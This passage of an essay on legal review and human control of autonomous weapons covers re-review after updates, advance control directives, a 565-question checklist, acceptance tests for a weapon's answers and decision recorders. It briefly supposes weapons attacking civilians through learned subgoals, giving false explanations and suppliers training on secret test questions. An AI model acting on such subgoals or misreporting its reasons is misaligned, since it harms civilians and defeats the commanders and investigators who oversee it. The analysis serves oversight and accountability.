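Under US Army rules, a modification that substantially changes a fielded weapon's intended use or expected effects invalidates the original legal opinion, and the Army's lawyers have to review the weapon again. It isn't clear whether retraining a weapon to recognise a new disguise counts as a substantial change. The weapon is still meant to attack tanks, but its effects may have changed in ways nobody intended. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, states could draw on their experience of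 reviewing cyber weapons, which also evolve.

Comparing the weapon's answers before and after an update is a better way to decide whether it needs a new review than measuring the size of the update, since a small change to a threshold can matter more than thousands of new lines of display code. Suppose engineers run both versions on 5,000 test scenes and the decision changes in 40. In 38, the new version correctly attacks a disguised tank that the old one missed, but in the other two it attacks a lorry loaded with tyres. Those two scenes are a good reason for a new review, even though the update improved the weapon's overall accuracy. If no decision about a civilian object had changed, a shorter check might be enough, provided the test scenes included objects that the new disguise resembles.

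### Advance control directives

A review covers a type of weapon, while a commander has to decide about a mission. Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders prepare an "advance control directive", a document that fixes what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. The preparation would work roughly like this:

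1. The commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists build a digital copy of the weapon and its surroundings.
2. They run missions at a pace people can follow. They slow down a defence against cyberattacks that acts faster than people can think, and speed up an underwater vehicle's long, uneventful voyage.
3. They vary the conditions, and can include faulty sensors and delayed messages.
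4. The commander decides what the system may do in each situation, and signs the resulting directive.
5. After the mission, they compare the system's record with the simulation and revise the next directive.

For the radar-hunting drone, the team might simulate the bus that passes at noon and find that the drone attacks anyway. The commander could then forbid attacks between 11:45 and 12:15, or order the drone to circle if a large vehicle comes within 100 metres of the radar. This lets the commander address the risk to the bus before launch, even though the operator can't question the drone about it in flight.

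Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive, including the system's vulnerabilities, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The nine do not include a record of the situations the team tried and what the system did in each. A directive should include one, so that a commander who takes over the drone can see that the team had tested it with a bus but not with a crowd.

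Devitt cites considerable evidence that the medical precedent, advance care directives, often fails to achieve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients can't foresee the choices they will face. War is at least as hard to foresee. She replies that engineers can limit a machine to certain functions, and that it can't change its mind about the agreement or depart from the authorised actions. That is true of a boundary enforced in code, but a learned policy could still attack near crowds it was directed to avoid, unless separate software blocks such attacks.

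One remedy is to have the weapon check whether the directive's assumptions still hold. One question on a checklist described below is whether a system can compare the conditions assumed before a long mission with what it senses just before acting, and abort if they differ. If the directive assumed an empty road and the drone's camera detects eight vehicles, the drone would return. This check protects people only against changes the drone can detect. A camera could count vehicles but wouldn't reveal that a warehouse had become a shelter.

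A patient's directive can lose its validity if doctors gave the patient misleading or insufficient information. Devitt argues that a commander who signs a directive after receiving only part of the relevant information likewise can't bear full moral responsibility for the result. An officer can authorise a mission by ticking forty boxes in five minutes and learn almost nothing about it. Devitt proposes a method but gives no results, so it has yet to be tested whether commanders who prepare such directives make better decisions.

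### Operator training and the 565 questions

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) compiled the checklist in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for CNA, an American research organisation that works for the Navy. The checklist has 565 questions to settle before people hand a decision to a machine. The researchers drew the questions from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, and sorted them into 13 groups, such as legal accountability, command and control, testing, training, and how long and how far a mission extends.

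The list has two intended uses. A buyer can turn a question into a contract requirement, so that "Does the system record all commands it receives?" becomes "The system shall record all commands it receives." A commander can use the questions as a checklist before a mission. The first use is much more realistic, because at one minute per question the whole list would take nearly nine and a half hours. Most answers, such as where the training data came from, don't change from day to day. Before a mission, a crew needs to ask only the questions whose answers do change, including whether the list of protected sites is up to date and whether the link will work for the whole mission.

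A supplier could also answer yes to many of the questions without telling buyers much. One question is whether the system can distinguish between retreating and surrendering forces, and a supplier could say yes if the system did so in 70% of tests. Another is whether the system can give explanations that the operator understands, and a supplier could say yes even if the explanations were false. Buyers would have to add an error rate and a test to each question.

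The training questions are more demanding. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether all commanders and users know the weapon's technical limits, and whether they can recognise failures such as "adversarial spoofing", in which an enemy deceives the sensors, and "concept drift", in which the world gradually stops matching the training data. They also ask whether operators able to override the weapon can recognise a legally doubtful decision. Devitt adds that commanders need practice in reasoning about probabilities and complex hypothetical situations.

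Instructors could show trainees 50 scenes, have them predict what the drone would do in each, and then run its software to check. This would help trainees learn when this particular drone makes mistakes, which they can't learn from a lecture on drift. A trainee who predicts 44 correctly can discuss the other six with the instructors. If most trainees get the same scene wrong, it probably belongs in the manual as a warning. Instructors should repeat the exercise after every major update, since experience with the old version can mislead operators.

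### An acceptance test for answers

Before a crew relies on a weapon's answers, the buyer needs to know how often they are false. Suppose an army requires that fewer than 1% of answers be false. If exactly 1% were false, the chance that *n* randomly chosen questions would all get true answers is 0.99ⁿ. The army wants this chance to be no more than 5%, so that a weapon which misses the standard would rarely pass:

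0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The weapon therefore has to answer 299 questions with no false answers. The army has to ask more questions if it allows some false answers or wants a stricter standard.

| Standard, with 95% confidence | False answers allowed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% false | 0 | 299 |
| Fewer than 1% false | 1 | 473 |
| Fewer than 1% false | 2 | 628 |
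| Fewer than 0.1% false | 0 | 2,995 |

Suppliers will often fail the test even with a weapon that meets the standard. One that gives false answers 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 questions without a mistake, and its supplier will want to try again. The army must then count every attempt, because a weapon that gives false answers 1% of the time also has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

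A standard that allows 1% of answers to be false may still be too weak. At that rate, a crew that asks 12 questions before each launch will get at least one false answer before about 11% of launches (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11).

The calculation holds only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions crews will ask in the field. Suppose a drone always answers truthfully about open country but gives false answers to one in five questions about places with civilians. If only 1% of the test questions concern such places, the overall error rate is 0.2%, and the drone has a 55% chance of passing. A crew near a town might ask about such places half the time, and one in ten of the drone's answers would then be false.

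The army should therefore test each important kind of question separately, with 299 questions about protected sites, another 299 about lost links, and so on. Rewording one question 299 times would not be enough, because the answers could all be true or all be false for the same reason. The examiners should also keep the questions secret from the supplier, who could otherwise train the weapon on them. Stumborg and colleagues suggest having someone independent of the defence department witness the tests.

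Examiners also need to know the correct answers. For a what-if question, they can run the weapon's software in a simulation of that situation and compare its behaviour with its answer. For a why-question, they can use the faithfulness tests that change the alleged reason and check whether the decision changes. If the simulator differs from the real world, an answer that is correct in simulation may be wrong on a real street, so examiners need to repeat some scenes with a real, unarmed drone.

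### What a recorder has to keep

States also have to investigate after an attack goes wrong. According to *Algorithmic fog of war*, the law of armed conflict requires them to prevent repeat violations and, in the gravest cases, to prosecute those responsible. If several weapons share the faulty software, the state has to correct all of them. Investigators therefore need to find out why a weapon attacked, which a log of its actions may not show.

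Suppose a drone sent to destroy a radar attacks a bakery van, and its log reads "10:42:07, turned north; 10:42:15, detected vehicle; 10:42:21, attacked vehicle". The log leaves out the drone's goal and the options it rejected, so it fits three different explanations. The classifier may have scored the van at 0.71 as a radar, just above the threshold of 0.70. The drone may have recognised the van as an ordinary vehicle but attacked it as a subgoal, to remove what it treated as the radar's guard. Or it may have found the real radar, rejected it because it was too close to a hospital, and attacked the van as the next best match. Engineers would have to correct the classifier in the first case, the subgoal in the second, and the choice of fallback in the third.

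Stumborg and colleagues think a recorder should hold much more than such a log. Their list includes the identity assigned to each detected object, the system's confidence in values such as the object's position and velocity, and the weapon's position relative to forbidden areas. It also includes all commands, the names of the responsible operator and commander, the software version and its training data, lost connections, malfunctions, and the time of every entry. Investigators should be able to trace each decision back to these inputs and to the military objective it served. The list doesn't explicitly include the system's confidence in an identification, such as the 0.71 for the van, or the rejected options and their scores.

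Investigators can recover this information if they can replay the decision exactly. To do this, they:

1. load the same version of the software, with the same settings, maps and orders;
2. restore what the software had in memory just before the decision, such as objects it was already tracking;
3. feed in the recorded sensor data at the original times, with the same random numbers if the software uses any;
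4. check that it makes the same decision;
5. change one input at a time, as Debrief does for the simulated pilot, for example by removing the dish from the van's roof.

If the fourth step fails, the record is incomplete, and any explanation based on the replay is doubtful. Even a small omission can cause this. If the recorder compresses the video to save space, the classifier receives slightly different pixels in the replay, which could move the van's score from 0.71 to 0.69. The recorder should keep the exact images from the last seconds before each attack. It should also keep the goal, the leading options and their scores in case the replay fails. A weapon that uses a learned policy has no written goal to record, so its sensor data and the values it gave to each action matter more.

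Many of these weapons explode on their targets and destroy the memory card that holds their records. This is a bigger problem than storage space, which rarely runs short. An hour of compressed video at 5 megabits per second takes up about 2.25 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap card. Sending that video over a weak link of 100 kilobits per second would take 50 hours, but a two-kilobyte summary of the last decision would take less than a fifth of a second. A drone that has to keep radio silence can't send even the summary. Its crew can at least keep a copy of the software, maps and orders it carried at launch, so that investigators have to reconstruct only what it sensed.

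Good records also make it harder to avoid blame. *Algorithmic fog of war* warns that an opaque weapon can shield its users from punishment, because courts seldom punish people for results they couldn't foresee. It cites an American fraud case in which a trader's algorithm manipulated a market. The court found that he intended this, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that would do it. If the algorithm had learned to manipulate the market by itself, the prosecution might well have failed. A signed directive and a record of the questions a commander asked would be evidence of what the commander knew. That could tempt some commanders not to ask, so the record should also show which questions the rules required and whether anyone skipped them.

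### Secrecy, capture and pressure to field quickly

The people best placed to answer questions about a weapon often have reasons not to. A supplier, for example, may treat its training data and network weights as trade secrets. An army can avoid part of this dispute by requiring access to a working copy of the software, so that its own examiners can test what the weapon does in any scene they choose without seeing how the supplier trained it. But these tests can't establish whether the training scenes had something misleading in common, so the contract should also let a few reviewers inspect the data under a duty of confidentiality. The army has to insist on these terms before it buys, while the supplier could still lose the sale by refusing.

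Classification keeps answers from the public and other states, and sometimes from the crew. Stumborg and colleagues recommend publishing as much documentation as possible without exposing operational weaknesses. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) accepts that states have legitimate reasons for secrecy but suggests they could share how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards. Sharing this could build some confidence between rivals, though it wouldn't prove that a particular weapon passed its review honestly. The crew needs more information than outsiders do, and can be told about a limit even if the reason for it is secret.

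If an enemy captured a drone and learned that it never attacks within 300 metres of a hospital, they could park radars near hospitals. A function that answers questions would make the rule easier to discover, since the captors could ask the drone about it. Engineers can reduce this risk by leaving the function off the drone and running it only on a copy of the system at the base.

The recorder needs different protection, because erasing it when the drone crashes would keep it from investigators as well as the enemy. Engineers could instead have the drone encrypt each entry with a public key, so that only someone with the private key at headquarters can read it. This doesn't fully protect the rules, because the drone must read its own software to fly, and a skilled captor may be able to extract the software.

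All these arrangements can fail if a weapon is rushed into service. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a weapon's buyers used waivers or accelerated procedures to skip tests, and whether they documented this. The ICRC (2026) warns of a trend towards looser limits on where forces use autonomous weapons and against which targets. Each time the limits loosen, new questions are needed, because testing a weapon against warships at sea gives little evidence of how it will perform against vehicles in a town.

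McKee and Colclough think the Army's central review office can't keep up with the pace of change in Ukraine. They propose letting lawyers in the field do preliminary reviews, or having headquarters approve a base system and commanders in the region approve modifications to it. They also suggest a faster central board that uses AI to help sort cases. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers on the battlefield always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who do, which counts against the first proposal. A legal adviser may also find it hard to refuse an update that the commander wants immediately.

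The second proposal is more promising if headquarters supplies the test scenes and decides in advance which changes the region may approve. In the tyre example, engineers in the field could run the 5,000 scenes overnight. If no decision about a civilian object changed, the regional lawyer could approve the update for a few days while headquarters checked it. Because the decisions about the two lorries did change, the update would go back to headquarters at once. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* recommends starting reviews as early as possible, involving several disciplines, and training military lawyers in the systems they examine. Starting early would help most with rushed reviews, because engineers can still change a weapon cheaply before a factory has built a thousand of them.
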